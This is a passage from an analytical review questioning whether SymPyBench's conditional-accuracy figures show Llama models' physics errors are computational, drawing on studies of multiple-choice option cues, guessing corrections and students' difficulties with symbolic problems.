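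Imani and colleagues caution that multiple-choice formats can supply cues or scaffolding that help a model with only partial understanding, so a high conditional accuracy doesn't fully rule out conceptual gaps. They raise this about the comparison between free-form and multiple-choice answers, but it also matters when both versions are multiple choice, because four formulas may provide more cues than four numbers.

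### Comparison with unconditional accuracy

The conditional figures are close to the unconditional ones. Maverick chose the right formula on 95.70% of all MC-Symbolic questions and on 95.00% of those it had failed in MC-Numerical, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Scout's rate fell by 2.0 points. On questions the models had failed in free-form, both rates fell by less than 0.3 points. Knowing that either model had failed another version of a problem would hardly help predict whether it would choose the right formula.

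Maverick failed only 4.30% of the MC-Symbolic questions but 34.77% of the MC-Numerical ones. The lower limit described earlier is therefore 1 − 4.30/34.77, or 87.6%, so Maverick's figure would have been high whatever caused its numerical failures. Scout's lower limit was 64.7%.

405B did 3.7 points better on formulas after failing in the MC-Numerical format and 7.3 points better after failing in the free-form format. If missing concepts had caused these failures, it should have done worse. The published rates imply that 405B chose the right formula on about 61% of the problems it failed numerically but only about 55% of those it solved.

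These comparisons and the calculations that follow combine figures from separate published tables, which may cover slightly different sets of problems. The two multiple-choice accuracies should be close to the right baseline because the benchmark has both versions only for single-part problems. The free-form accuracies (57.69% for Maverick, 44.44% for Scout and 24.95% for 405B) can't serve as a baseline because they also include the many problems with several parts.

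MC-Numerical failures overlap somewhat more with free-form failures. When the model had failed the free-form version, its MC-Numerical accuracy was lower than usual by 5.1 points for Maverick, 1.2 points for Scout and 5.4 points for 405B. Some overlap is expected, since both versions require the calculation.

The same figures suggest that formatting accounts for fewer than half of each model's free-form failures on these problems. A model that reached the right result in the free-form version but wrote it badly should usually be able to pick that result from a list. Maverick did so for 60.18% of the problems it had failed. If it guessed among the four options whenever it could not work out the answer, it worked out about 47% of them (0.6018 less 0.25, divided by 0.75). The equivalent figures are 28% for Scout and 39% for 405B. Formatting could account for more of the failures if the models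 often slipped on MC-Numerical questions that they could do.

### A simple model of the errors

The authors' reading implies that a model needs the concept to answer MC-Symbolic questions and also needs a correct calculation to answer MC-Numerical ones. It also implies that a model lacking what it needs will guess and be right 25% of the time. From these assumptions we can predict a conditional accuracy and compare it with the published one.

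Let c be the share of problems for which the model has the concept, and let m be the share for which it has the concept and also calculates correctly. Then:

MC-Symbolic accuracy = c + 0.25(1 − c), so c = (MC-Symbolic accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

MC-Numerical accuracy = m + 0.25(1 − m), so m = (MC-Numerical accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

This is the usual correction for guessing. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to four-option questions on atmospheric science.

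For Maverick, c is 0.9427 and m is 0.5364. Out of 10,000 problems, it would have the concept for 9,427 and also complete the calculation for 5,364 of those. It would guess the number on the other 4,636 problems and get three quarters of them wrong, giving 3,477 numerical failures. In 3,047 of these failures, it has the concept and therefore chooses the right formula. In the other 430, it lacks the concept and guesses the right formula about 108 times. The predicted conditional accuracy is (3,047 + 108)/3,477, or 90.7%.

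For Scout, c is 0.753 and m is 0.301, and the same steps give 73.6%.

| Model | MC-Symbolic, all | Predicted after MC-Numerical failure | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 95.70% | 90.7% | 95.00% |
| Scout | 81.51% | 73.6% | 79.55% |
| 405B | 57.21% | No valid prediction | 60.93% |

The published figures are much closer to the unconditional accuracies than to the predictions. If shared concepts worked as assumed, Maverick's rate would have dropped by 5.0 points and Scout's by 7.9.

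405B doesn't fit at all. Its c is 0.429 and its m is 0.459, so it would have to calculate correctly on more problems than it has the concept for. This happens because its numerical accuracy (59.42%) is higher than its symbolic accuracy (57.21%), which is impossible if MC-Numerical requires everything that MC-Symbolic does and more.

A sharper test is to reverse the comparison and check how often a model solves the numerical version of problems it failed in MC-Symbolic. On this reading, a model fails MC-Symbolic only if it lacks the concept, so it would have to guess on the numerical version and would get 25% right. The paper doesn't report the actual share, but it can be calculated from the tables. Maverick failed both versions of about 1.74% of problems (5.00% of 34.77%). That is 40% of its symbolic failures, so it got the other 60% right numerically. The same calculation gives 42% for Scout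 and 63% for 405B.

So when 405B chose the wrong formula, it still chose the right number about 63% of the time. Even after correction for guessing, it could apparently work out the number in about half of these cases. Many of its failures on MC-Symbolic were therefore probably not due to a missing concept, though the authors infer conceptual gaps from them.

### How many of the numerical failures were conceptual?

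The table shows the conceptual share calculated with the formula derived earlier, first with two guess rates and no slips, and then with a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate estimated from the problems each model solved numerically. On those problems, Maverick chose the wrong formula about 4% of the time, Scout 16% and 405B 45%.

| Model | g = 0.25, no slips | g = 0.50, no slips | g = 0.25, estimated slip rate |
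|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Scout | 27% | 41% | 7% |
| 405B | 52% | 78% | Below zero |

The two columns without slips support the authors' ranking of the models. They also suggest that conceptual errors could be common in Scout, which the authors grouped with Maverick as having strong conceptual reasoning. When the calculation allows for slips, however, Scout's share falls to 7%, and 405B's becomes negative, which rules out the assumed error rates for that model. Other estimates for 405B go as high as 78%, and the published data don't show which assumptions to prefer.

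The share of Maverick's numerical failures that could be conceptual is small in all three columns. It would be large only if the model could often find the right formula without understanding the concept. At a guess rate of 0.90, for example, the share would be half.

### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation for Maverick's scores is the one the study gives, that the model makes few conceptual errors on these problems. Its few symbolic failures could then be mostly slips unrelated to its numerical failures, which would explain why its conditional accuracy matches its unconditional accuracy. The manual check supports this explanation, but almost all the evidence from the scores is in the unconditional figure. Maverick picks the right formula 95.7% of the time, so it either knows the relations or can find them from the options, and conditioning on numerical failure adds very little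 to that evidence.

Option cues would also make the two accuracies equal. If the form of the options revealed the answer, Maverick would choose correctly about as often on problems it did not understand as on those it did. Cues can help on numerical questions too, where Ran and colleagues saw models calculate a badly wrong value and then select the nearest option. Conditional accuracy can't distinguish the effect of cues from knowledge. For Maverick, the manual check favours computational errors, but this evidence is limited to 100 examples whose breakdown is unpublished. The case for computational errors is weaker for Scout, which also fails nearly a fifth of the symbolic questions for unknown reasons.

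A third possibility is that the versions test partly different abilities, so neither is simply the other with a step removed. Format can change results substantially. In one paired scenario in *ClinEdge*, about a degenerative neck condition, one of seven models passed the multiple-choice version, while all seven passed the free-response version. This explanation fits 405B's results better than missing concepts does, because it would account for the many problems on which the model chose the wrong formula but the right number.

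405B may also have been run or graded incorrectly. Microsoft's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, a catalogue page, reproduces Meta's test results, in which 405B and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B are close. 405B scored 73.8 to the smaller model's 77.0 on a mathematics test, 49.0 to 50.5 on graduate-level science questions, and 73.3 to 68.9 on MMLU-Pro. On SymPyBench, 405B got 34.45% of all questions fully right, while Llama 3.3 70B got 54.17%. Scout, which has the same overall capability score as 405B in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Scout*, got 50.17%. The other tests differ from SymPyBench, so they can't prove a fault, but a 20-point gap between models that usually score about the same needs an explanation.

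Most of 405B's deficit is in the free-form questions. The paper describes it as weaker across all formats, but 405B beat Scout by nearly 12 points on MC-Numerical. A lack of physics knowledge should have lowered that score too, so the deficit may instead come from long answers being cut off or from the grader misjudging 405B's style of answer.

One result does favour the authors' view of 405B. They grouped all versions of each underlying problem, including those with changed wording or numbers, and counted the groups in which a model got every version wrong. This happened in 30.16% of groups for 405B, 14.29% for Scout and 9.52% for Maverick. Missing concepts would produce this kind of consistent failure. However, problems with several parts have only free-form versions, so a fault that affected 405B's free-form answers would also raise its rate.

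On balance, the results are compatible with the study's diagnosis of Maverick, leave its diagnosis of Scout uncertain, and give little support to its claim that 405B's errors were conceptual.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't report the counts behind the conditional accuracies, but we can partly work out the size of the test from its other tables. All six multiple-choice accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 860, which would be 172 questions asked in each of the five runs. The rates for groups of problems are consistent with 63 groups for each of these three models. Although the benchmark is large, these results seem to depend on a few dozen underlying problems.

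The conditional figures can't be simple proportions of those 860 answers. Maverick would have 299 failures on MC-Numerical, and 95.00% isn't possible because 284 successes would give 94.98% and 285 would give 95.32%. The other two models' figures fail the same check. Imani and colleagues must have used a different subset, paired the answers differently or averaged over problems, but the paper doesn't explain which. A problem may also have several versions of its numbers and wording, in which case the figures also depend on whether one wrong answer counted as a failure.

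The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the missing counts make the uncertainty hard to judge. If Maverick's 95.00% came from about 299 independent answers, the 95% interval would run from roughly 92% to 97%. But repeated answers to the same question are not independent. If the figure came from 19 correct out of 20 problems, the interval would be 76% to 99%, which includes the 90.7% predicted by the simple model. There may be too little data to reject that model for Maverick.

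Chance could also explain why 405B did better on formulas after a numerical failure. Even if all 860 answers were independent, a six-point difference between failed and solved problems would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The study's reading is still unsupported, because it requires success on formulas to be less common after a numerical failure, and the figures show no sign of that.

*ClinEdge* reports its much smaller comparison in more detail, and gives an interval of 25% to 53% for the share of verdicts that changed with the format. A sign test found no clear tendency for either format to be easier (p = 0.45). The paper also lists the counts for each scenario, which show that six of the ten cases in which a model passed only the free-response version came from the neck scenario. One or two unusual problems could affect SymPyBench's conditional accuracies in the same way, but readers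 cannot check whether they do.

The paper reports no retest baseline, although its five runs of each model were enough to calculate one. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of Maverick's numerical failures recurred consistently enough to need a diagnosis.

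## Does choosing the right option show that the model knows the concept?

Maverick's high scores on SymPyBench's formula questions are only good evidence that it knows the concepts if the guess rate is low. The usual figure of 25% assumes that a model without the concept guesses blindly, but a model that can read the options will often do better.

### Finding the right option without solving the problem

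A model can do better than random guessing by eliminating options. In the fan problem, one of the four numerical options gives a stopping time of −0.327 s. A duration can't be negative, so a model can discard this option without knowing anything about rotation, and a guess among the other three is right 33% of the time. A model can often eliminate formulas by checking units, because a distractor with a missing term or a different combination of variables may give metres when the question asks for seconds. This doesn't work for the fan formulas, whose distractors differ from the right answer only by a sign or a factor of two.

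A model can also work backwards by putting each option into the equation and keeping the one that fits. If the problem leads to x³ + x = 10 and the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model can find x = 2 without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. It still has to set up the right equation, so its success is good evidence that it understands the concept, but not that it can do the algebra.

Picking the nearest value also hides errors. A model that makes a slip in the fan problem and gets 5.4 rad/s² will probably choose 5.16. If the options are far apart, a wrong formula may also give a number closest to the right option. SymPyBench partly prevents this, because a model that uses one of the anticipated wrong formulas will find its exact result among the options.

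The remaining method needs no physics at all, and works even if the question is covered up. A person or program that makes distractors by altering one part of the right answer leaves the other parts intact. The right parts therefore appear more often than the altered ones, and the right option is the one that shares most parts with the others. The fan problem, as Imani and colleagues print it, shows how this works:

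| Option | MC-Symbolic | MC-Numerical | Matches with other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | α = ω/Δt; t = −ω/α_brake | 5.16 rad/s²; 0.327 s | 3 |
| B | α = ω/Δt; t = ω/α_brake | 5.16 rad/s²; 0.654 s | 2 |
| C | α = 2ω/Δt; t = −ω/α_brake | 10.32 rad/s²; 0.327 s | 1 |
| D | α = ω/Δt; t = −ω/(2α_brake) | 5.16 rad/s²; −0.327 s | 2 |

Option A has the same part (a) as B and D and the same part (b) as C, which makes three matches. No other option has more than two. A is the right answer in both versions, so a person could find it just by counting matches.

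Most of the benchmark's multiple-choice problems should have only one part, but the method also works on the pieces of a single formula. Suppose the right answer is kq/r² and the distractors are −kq/r², 2kq/r² and kq/r. Three of the four options have no minus sign, three have no factor of 2, and three have r². Only kq/r² has all three features. These pieces are much harder to see once each formula is reduced to a single number, so the cue is probably stronger in MC-Symbolic than in MC-Numerical. It could explain part of the gap between the two formats that Imani and colleagues attribute to arithmetic and units. Whether Maverick used the cue is unknown, but an evaluator could measure the cue's strength by scoring a short program that picks the option that shares the most features with the others.

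### Exploitation and conditional accuracy

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* measured how much models gain from options, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The models saw the question alone, the question with its options, or the options alone. In another condition they reasoned about the question first and saw the options only afterwards. The study defines exploitation as:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

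Here A_MC is accuracy with the options visible, A_FT is accuracy in free text, and k is the number of options. The formula compares a model's actual score with options to the score it would get if it solved the same problems as in free text and guessed blindly on the rest. For example, a model with 60% accuracy in free text should reach 70% with four options, since it would guess a quarter of the other 40% correctly. If it reaches 92%, E is 22 percentage points.

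E is closely related to conditional accuracy. If the model never loses a problem by seeing the options, then:

E = (1 − A_FT) × (CA − 1/k)

In the example, the model fails 40% of the problems in free text and gets 80% of those right when given options, so E = 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.22. Imani and colleagues would read this success as a sign of knowledge, while this study calls it exploitation. The extra 22 points reflect real knowledge if the model had misplaced decimal points in free text, but they reflect cues if it lacked the concepts.

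Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models generally had higher exploitation scores too, although the top three scores came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Strong models have less room to gain. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% without options, and guessing blindly among four options on the questions it missed would raise that to 83%, so its E could not exceed 17 points however well it used the cues.

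The study also checked how often a model had picked the value nearest to its own wrong answer when it was right only with options. The table gives this share for some of the models. The last column shows how often a model gave the right answer in free text but chose the wrong letter when it had to pick an option straight after its reasoning.

| Model | Gains due to picking the nearest answer | Right in free text, then wrong letter |
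|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.7% | 31.4% |

For reasoning models the average share was about 23%, so most of their gains came from something else.

To see whether models depended on the right answer being present, the study put a "none of the above" option into every question. In a quarter of the four-option questions, this option replaced the right answer, and in the rest it replaced a wrong one. A model that works out the answer should notice when it is missing. When the right answer was missing, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. Some of those wrong choices must come from problems the model could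 not solve in any format. But when the right answer was present, the model rejected it only 6% of the time, so having the right option there clearly helped.

### Cues in the options alone

If a model can beat chance without seeing the question, the options must contain cues. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Qwen3 32B beat chance by 13 points this way. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where chance is 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so chance is 10%. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA.

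These figures show that the cues exist, but a model in an ordinary evaluation has not had this training. Without it, Qwen3 4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model does not have to use the cues when it is given the question.

SymPyBench may be less vulnerable than these benchmarks because its problems began as open questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, most of the benchmarks on which models scored below chance without seeing the question had also begun as free text and gained their options later. However, the wrong options in most of those benchmarks came from real mistakes by other models. Such mistakes need not resemble the right answer as SymPyBench's edited formulas do, so the overlap cue may be weaker in those benchmarks than in SymPyBench.

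Chandak and colleagues have more direct evidence from mathematics. They gave Qwen2.5 7B the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with and without answer options. The two sets of marks agreed poorly, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. They treat these cases as false positives, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether a model can produce correct answers. But these cases would also include any in which the model knew the method and made an arithmetic slip.

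Options-only tests may exaggerate the problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis. Balepur and colleagues regard only the first kind of choice as a problem.

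To separate the two, they asked three strong models to answer from the options alone and guess the original question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. This reduced the apparent share of TruthfulQA items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged items from their 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

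This is a good reason not to use options-only accuracy directly as a guess rate, but it is less reassuring when the options are formulas. Four expressions for angular acceleration and stopping time make it easy to infer what the fan question asks, so a model could infer the question and still choose by counting matches. *BenchMarker* would not flag that item. A stable ranking doesn't remove the concern either, because conditional accuracy is about why one model fails particular problems, and cues that help every model equally would not change the ranking.

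### The same problems by option and by program

Ran and colleagues tested how answer options affect models' performance on scientific calculations while building AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 atmospheric science problems released in August 2026. Models answer these problems by writing a short program, which the researchers run, so the computer does the arithmetic. To compare formats, they used 670 four-option problems from another group's benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, which has 67 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each. The model either chose a letter from the options (option mode) or wrote a program to calculate the answer without seeing them (code mode).

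| Model | Right option | Corrected for guessing | Right by code (within 5%) | Right by code (within 20%) | Gap, all problems | Gap, sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 26.7 |
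| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 | – |

The gaps, in percentage points, compare the corrected option score with the code score at the 20% tolerance. Before correction, option mode led by 30 to 45 points. Blind guessing explains some of that lead. A strict tolerance explains little of it, since accepting answers within 20% instead of 5% raised the code scores by only 2 to 3 points.

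Faulty problems explain more of the gap. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 templates as having a wrong answer key or an unclear question. Without them, the gap shrank to between 12 and 27 points. That range covers only three models, because Ran and colleagues took the option scores for the other three from AtmosSci-Bench, which reported results only for the full set.

We can calculate from the published accuracies that on the 190 flagged problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs gave the official answer about 14% of the time, but it chose the official option about 89% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures are about 8% and 66%. Where the official answer is wrong, correct physics should lead to a different one, so many of these choices must have depended on the options. In some responses, the model stated that its calculated value was not on the list, then chose the closest option. Other questions may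 only have been ambiguous, and the options may have shown the model which meaning the author intended. That is a legitimate way to use the options, but it still means that the two formats are different tests.

Code mode also requires a model to write a program, so a weak model may fail because it codes badly. Poor coding is unlikely to explain the gap for strong models. On AtmosCoder-Bench, the strong models that Ran and colleagues tested both ways did about equally well writing programs and answering in prose.

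Conditional accuracy must also have been high. The overall accuracies on the 480 sound problems imply that it was at least 75% for DeepSeek-V4-flash, 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54% for GPT-5.5, even with the 20% tolerance.

The computer did the arithmetic, so arithmetic slips can't have been the main cause of the failures. With figures this high, Imani and colleagues' interpretation would still class most of the failures as computational. The models could have made mistakes in algebra or unit conversion, but they could equally have used a wrong relation. High conditional accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of arithmetic errors than it seems, at least when the options are numbers.

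### When the model has the answer but doesn't produce it

Options can also help a model give an answer that it has but does not produce without them. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing some of its internal connections. They took questions that Qwen3 8B answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form, removed half of the model's connections, and asked the questions again. On more than a quarter of them, the pruned model could still select the right answer but no longer produced it in open form. The share ranged from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali, and hardly changed when the wrong options looked more like the right one.

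On questions where the pruned model could still select the right answer but no longer generate it, the first token of that answer had typically dropped only to third or fourth among the possible next tokens. Wen and colleagues also sampled ten random answers to every question the pruned model failed when it always took the most probable next token. At least one of the ten was right for 30% of these questions, compared with about 20% for the original model's own failures.

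They also tested whether a list of options helps merely by showing what an answer should look like. Accuracy in writing out the answer was 46.9% without a list, 42.2% with three wrong options and 75.8% with the right answer included. The list helped only when it contained the answer, which rules out a pure formatting effect. But the model could be either recognising something it knows or picking the most plausible candidate.

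The original model had answered every one of these questions unaided, which is better evidence that it had the knowledge. SymPyBench's conditional accuracy doesn't include such a check, although the benchmark's design would allow one. If a model fails a free-form problem with one set of numbers but solves it with several others, the correct answers are evidence that it knows the concept, and it gave them without options to choose from.

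It is uncertain how far the pruning results apply to physics, because the questions asked for short facts from a passage and required no calculation. The smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to select the answer. Still, the results show that a model can choose the right option after failing the open question without relying on a trick.

### Right reasoning with a wrong choice, and the reverse

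Some models do worse when given answer options. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) gave models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each one needed care. Google's Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it chose among four letters and 71.7% when it answered in its own words. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with the letters, at 81.7%, than in its own words, at 71.7%.

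On 14 cases, the 4B model was right in free text but wrong in multiple choice. In all 14, it chose the option of seeing a doctor within a few weeks, when the right answer was within 24 to 48 hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then assigned the letters to the four recommendations in every other possible order, and the model's average accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost the same as in free text. Its choices followed the content of the options more than their position, so it wasn't simply favoring one letter, but the original order had made it more likely to choose the wrong recommendation.

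This effect was measured on only 60 cases, with urgency ratings instead of calculations, so its size may not carry over to physics. It still matters for conditional accuracy, because it shows that slips on a multiple-choice version can be common and can depend on the order of the options. SymPyBench randomises the order, which prevents the same letter from always being right, but any single order can still mislead a model on a particular problem.

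Marking a model's choices and reasoning separately is the clearest way to see when they do not match. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 300 school arithmetic problems in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*. The five models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but both kinds of mismatch are clear: right choices with wrong reasoning, and wrong choices with right reasoning. In one condition, the options always included the right number, three wrong numbers and "something else".

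Google's Gemma 7B chose the right option on 202 problems but reasoned correctly on only 182, so at least 20 of its right choices came from faulty reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B reasoned correctly on 139 problems but chose the right option on only 32, so at least 107 of its sound solutions (77%) did not end in the right choice. An evaluator who saw only the letters would have thought that this model could hardly do arithmetic. Song and colleagues found that models sometimes guessed first and reasoned afterwards, or got a slightly wrong number and chose the nearest option. Others solved the problem and then picked the wrong letter or no letter.

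A model's choice may also be marked wrong because the question is flawed. *BenchMarker* flagged 10% of MMLU questions as having more than one correct answer, compared with 22% in MMLU-Pro, which adds distractors written by a language model. A language model also wrote SymPyBench's distractors, so some correct choices there could be mistaken for slips.

### How much a right choice is worth

A right choice shows only that the model chose the right option over three particular distractors. How strongly it suggests that the model has the concept depends on the guess rate g and the slip rate s. By Bayes' rule, a right choice multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by (1 − s)/g, and a wrong choice multiplies them by s/(1 − g). The table applies this rule, with illustrative rates, to a problem where the prior probability that the model has the concept is 1/2.

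| Test | g | s | Chance of concept after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four formulas, no useful cues | 0.25 | 0.10 | 78% | 12% |
| Four formulas, strong cues | 0.70 | 0.10 | 56% | 25% |
| Formula without options | 0.02 | 0.30 | 97% | 23% |

When there are strong cues to the right option, choosing it is only weak evidence that the model knows the concept. Making the distractors harder doesn't reliably solve this. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained beat chance by more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro has more options and its designers meant them to be harder.

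A better remedy is to hide the options until the model has finished reasoning. The model then has to set up the relation on its own and uses the options only to record its answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text ability when the options were hidden this way. Among models that could skip further reasoning, all but one did better when they saw the options from the start, after accounting for what they could achieve from the options alone.

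Even if the options are hidden at first, a reasoning model may start reasoning again when it sees them, and can then eliminate options or work backwards as before. Some models, such as Qwen3, let the evaluator switch off reasoning for the second step, but others don't. Models also make mistakes when matching an answer to a letter. In the table of model results, Qwen2.5 32B went from a right answer to a wrong letter 67.5% of the time. The evaluator should therefore record the formula the model wrote before it saw the options, and mark it separately from the letter. If the formula was wrong and the letter was right, the model probably got the answer from the options.

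Once the evaluator has that formula, the options add little. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* marked formula answers without options by subtracting the model's expression from the official one and using algebra software to check whether the difference simplified to zero. This accepts any equivalent form of the formula. A model is very unlikely to write the right formula by luck, so the guess rate is close to zero.

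Asking for a formula raises the slip rate. A model might use a different symbol from the answer key, substitute a number for a constant or make an algebraic mistake while rearranging, and the software would reject a formula based on the right physics. The prompt can prevent some of this by naming the symbols to use. Even then, a wrong formula is only moderate evidence that the model lacks the concept. But when a model has given a wrong number, a right formula is much stronger evidence of a computational error or formatting failure than a right choice among four options.

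## Is the symbolic version a test of the concept alone?

Replacing a problem's numbers with letters removes the arithmetic and the unit conversion, but it leaves more than the choice of relation. Many physics students who can solve a problem with numbers cannot solve it with letters, though they should be able to if choosing the relation were the only step left.

### Students who need the numbers

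In *Symbols*, Torigoe and Gladding compared the two forms on a 2007 final exam in introductory mechanics at the University of Illinois. Each of the 765 students received one of two versions at random. Ten multiple-choice questions used numbers in one version and letters in the other. The two groups had averaged 78.9 and 78.6 on their midterm exams, so they were about equally able.

| Question | Right with numbers | Right with letters | Gap (points) | Equations needed |
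|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 70.4% | 21.1 | Several, in turn |
| 2 | 93.3% | 56.8% | 36.5 | Several, in turn |
| 3 | 79.6% | 63.4% | 16.2 | Several, in turn |
| 4 | 90.5% | 82.3% | 8.2 | One |
| 5 | 44.9% | 31.9% | 13.0 | Several, in turn |
| 6 | 61.2% | 52.9% | 8.3 | Several, in turn |
| 7 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 0.4 | One |
| 8 | 33.2% | 29.8% | 3.4 | Several, in turn |
| 9 | 78.6% | 54.5% | 24.1 | Several, in turn |
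| 10 | 48.8% | 52.8% | −4.0 | Two, together |

On question 2, 6.7% of students failed with numbers and 43.2% failed with letters. No student saw both forms, but the groups were similar enough that we can apply the lower limit on conditional accuracy. At least 84% of the students who failed with letters would have answered correctly with numbers. By the reasoning behind conditional accuracy, most of them had the concept and failed because of some difficulty the letters added.

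Torigoe and Gladding looked for features shared by the questions with large gaps. They excluded questions 5 and 8, which were too hard even for many of the best students, and counted five large gaps among the rest (questions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9). All five needed several equations, which students could solve one after another. Three required replacing a letter in a general equation with a longer expression, such as v/2 for v. In four, students could reach a wrong option just by rearranging textbook equations. The questions without a large gap needed either a single equation or, in question 10, two equations with the same unknowns. Students have to set up both equations before calculating anything, so the method is the same with numbers as with letters.

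This pattern is plausible, but it comes from very few questions, the same ones Torigoe and Gladding used to derive their categories. They also counted question 4 as having virtually no gap, although its gap was 8.2 points, which is more than three times the standard error and almost equal to the 8.3-point gap on question 6. The two questions differ mainly in the results for the weakest quarter of the class, whose score was 14% lower with letters than with numbers on question 4 and 38% lower on question 6.

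### Why letters are harder

In *How numbers help students solve physics problems*, Torigoe (2011) asked 13 students to think aloud while solving problems with letters. Those who had trouble then tried the same problems with numbers. In one problem, a jet accelerates steadily from rest to a speed v in time t, and the student must find how far it has gone when it reaches v/2. The acceleration is v/t and the jet reaches v/2 after t/2, so the distance is ½(v/t)(t/2)² = vt/8. Two students used t for both times, cancelled it and got vt/2. Given 80 m/s and 90 s instead, both were about to enter the time when they realised they first had to find when the jet reached 40 m/s. Both then solved the problem correctly.

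In another problem, a tortoise moving at speed v passes a sleeping hare at a distance d from the finish. The hare wakes, and students must find the smallest acceleration that lets it catch the tortoise by the finish. The answer is 2v²/d, but five students got v²/(2d) because they used the tortoise's speed as the hare's final speed. In less than a minute, one of them changed her account of what v stood for.

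Numbers help prevent such mix-ups. A student who works step by step solves each equation for a number before starting the next, so two different speeds never share a letter in one equation. However, Torigoe always gave the symbolic version first, so students may have done better with numbers partly because it was their second attempt.

Torigoe and Gladding (2011), in *Connecting symbolic difficulties with failure in physics*, found that most errors on symbolic questions came from confusion about what the symbols meant, and very few from mistakes in algebra. They also suggest in *Symbols* that letters may overload working memory, since each step leaves a longer expression to carry forward instead of a single number.

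The format can change how students solve a problem even when they get the answer right. Torigoe examined correct solutions to question 3, in which a constant force pushes a block for a known time to a known momentum. Of the students given numbers, 69% began by calculating the block's speed, compared with 28% of those given letters. About a third of those given letters began from an equation with more than one unknown, compared with 2% of those given numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters therefore changed more than the last step.

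A student who writes ½(v/t)t² for the jet has set up the wrong relation, which is a conceptual error by the definition used so far. Yet the same student sets up the right relation when the problem has numbers. A conceptual error on the symbolic version therefore doesn't show that the student lacked the concept when solving the numerical version. Torigoe argues in *Unpacking Symbolic Equations in Introductory Physics* (2015) that a question's format can't change how much physics a student knows, and that symbolic problems lead students to use habits that work only with numbers.

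Some evidence supports the opposite view, that symbolic questions are the better test of physics. Torigoe and Gladding found that scores on symbolic questions correlated more closely with students' overall performance than scores on numerical questions did. A student can solve some numerical problems by substituting values without fully understanding the equations.

### The gap without answer options

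The Illinois exam was multiple choice, so some of its gaps may have come from tempting wrong options. *Can Students Solve for x* (Creyts, Tarr and Alicea-Muñoz, 2025) avoided this by using open-ended exam problems with about 2,000 students at Georgia Tech over two semesters. The students scored significantly higher with numbers on four of eight problems and on ten of 25 parts, and never significantly higher with letters. Their scores did not differ on four control parts, such as drawing a diagram of forces.

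The gap was again largest among weaker students. Creyts (2025) reports an average gap of 12% for the bottom quarter of the class and 3% for the top quarter. The gap was undetectable on the final exams, which repeated topics from earlier in the course.

For *I generally hate numbers*, a 2026 follow-up, Tarr, Hill and colleagues read 875 exams to see when students put the numbers in. Some students kept the letters until the last line and only then calculated a value. They did the same work as students whose problem had only letters and had one more step to get right, yet they scored higher on three of the five parts.

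The differences were small. If you picked one student from each group at random, the chance that the one with numbers scored higher would be about nine percentage points greater than the chance that the other did. Students also chose when to substitute, so the comparison isn't fully random, and the ones who waited may have been stronger. Tarr and colleagues caution that they examined only two problems from a single exam.

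### What letters demand of a language model

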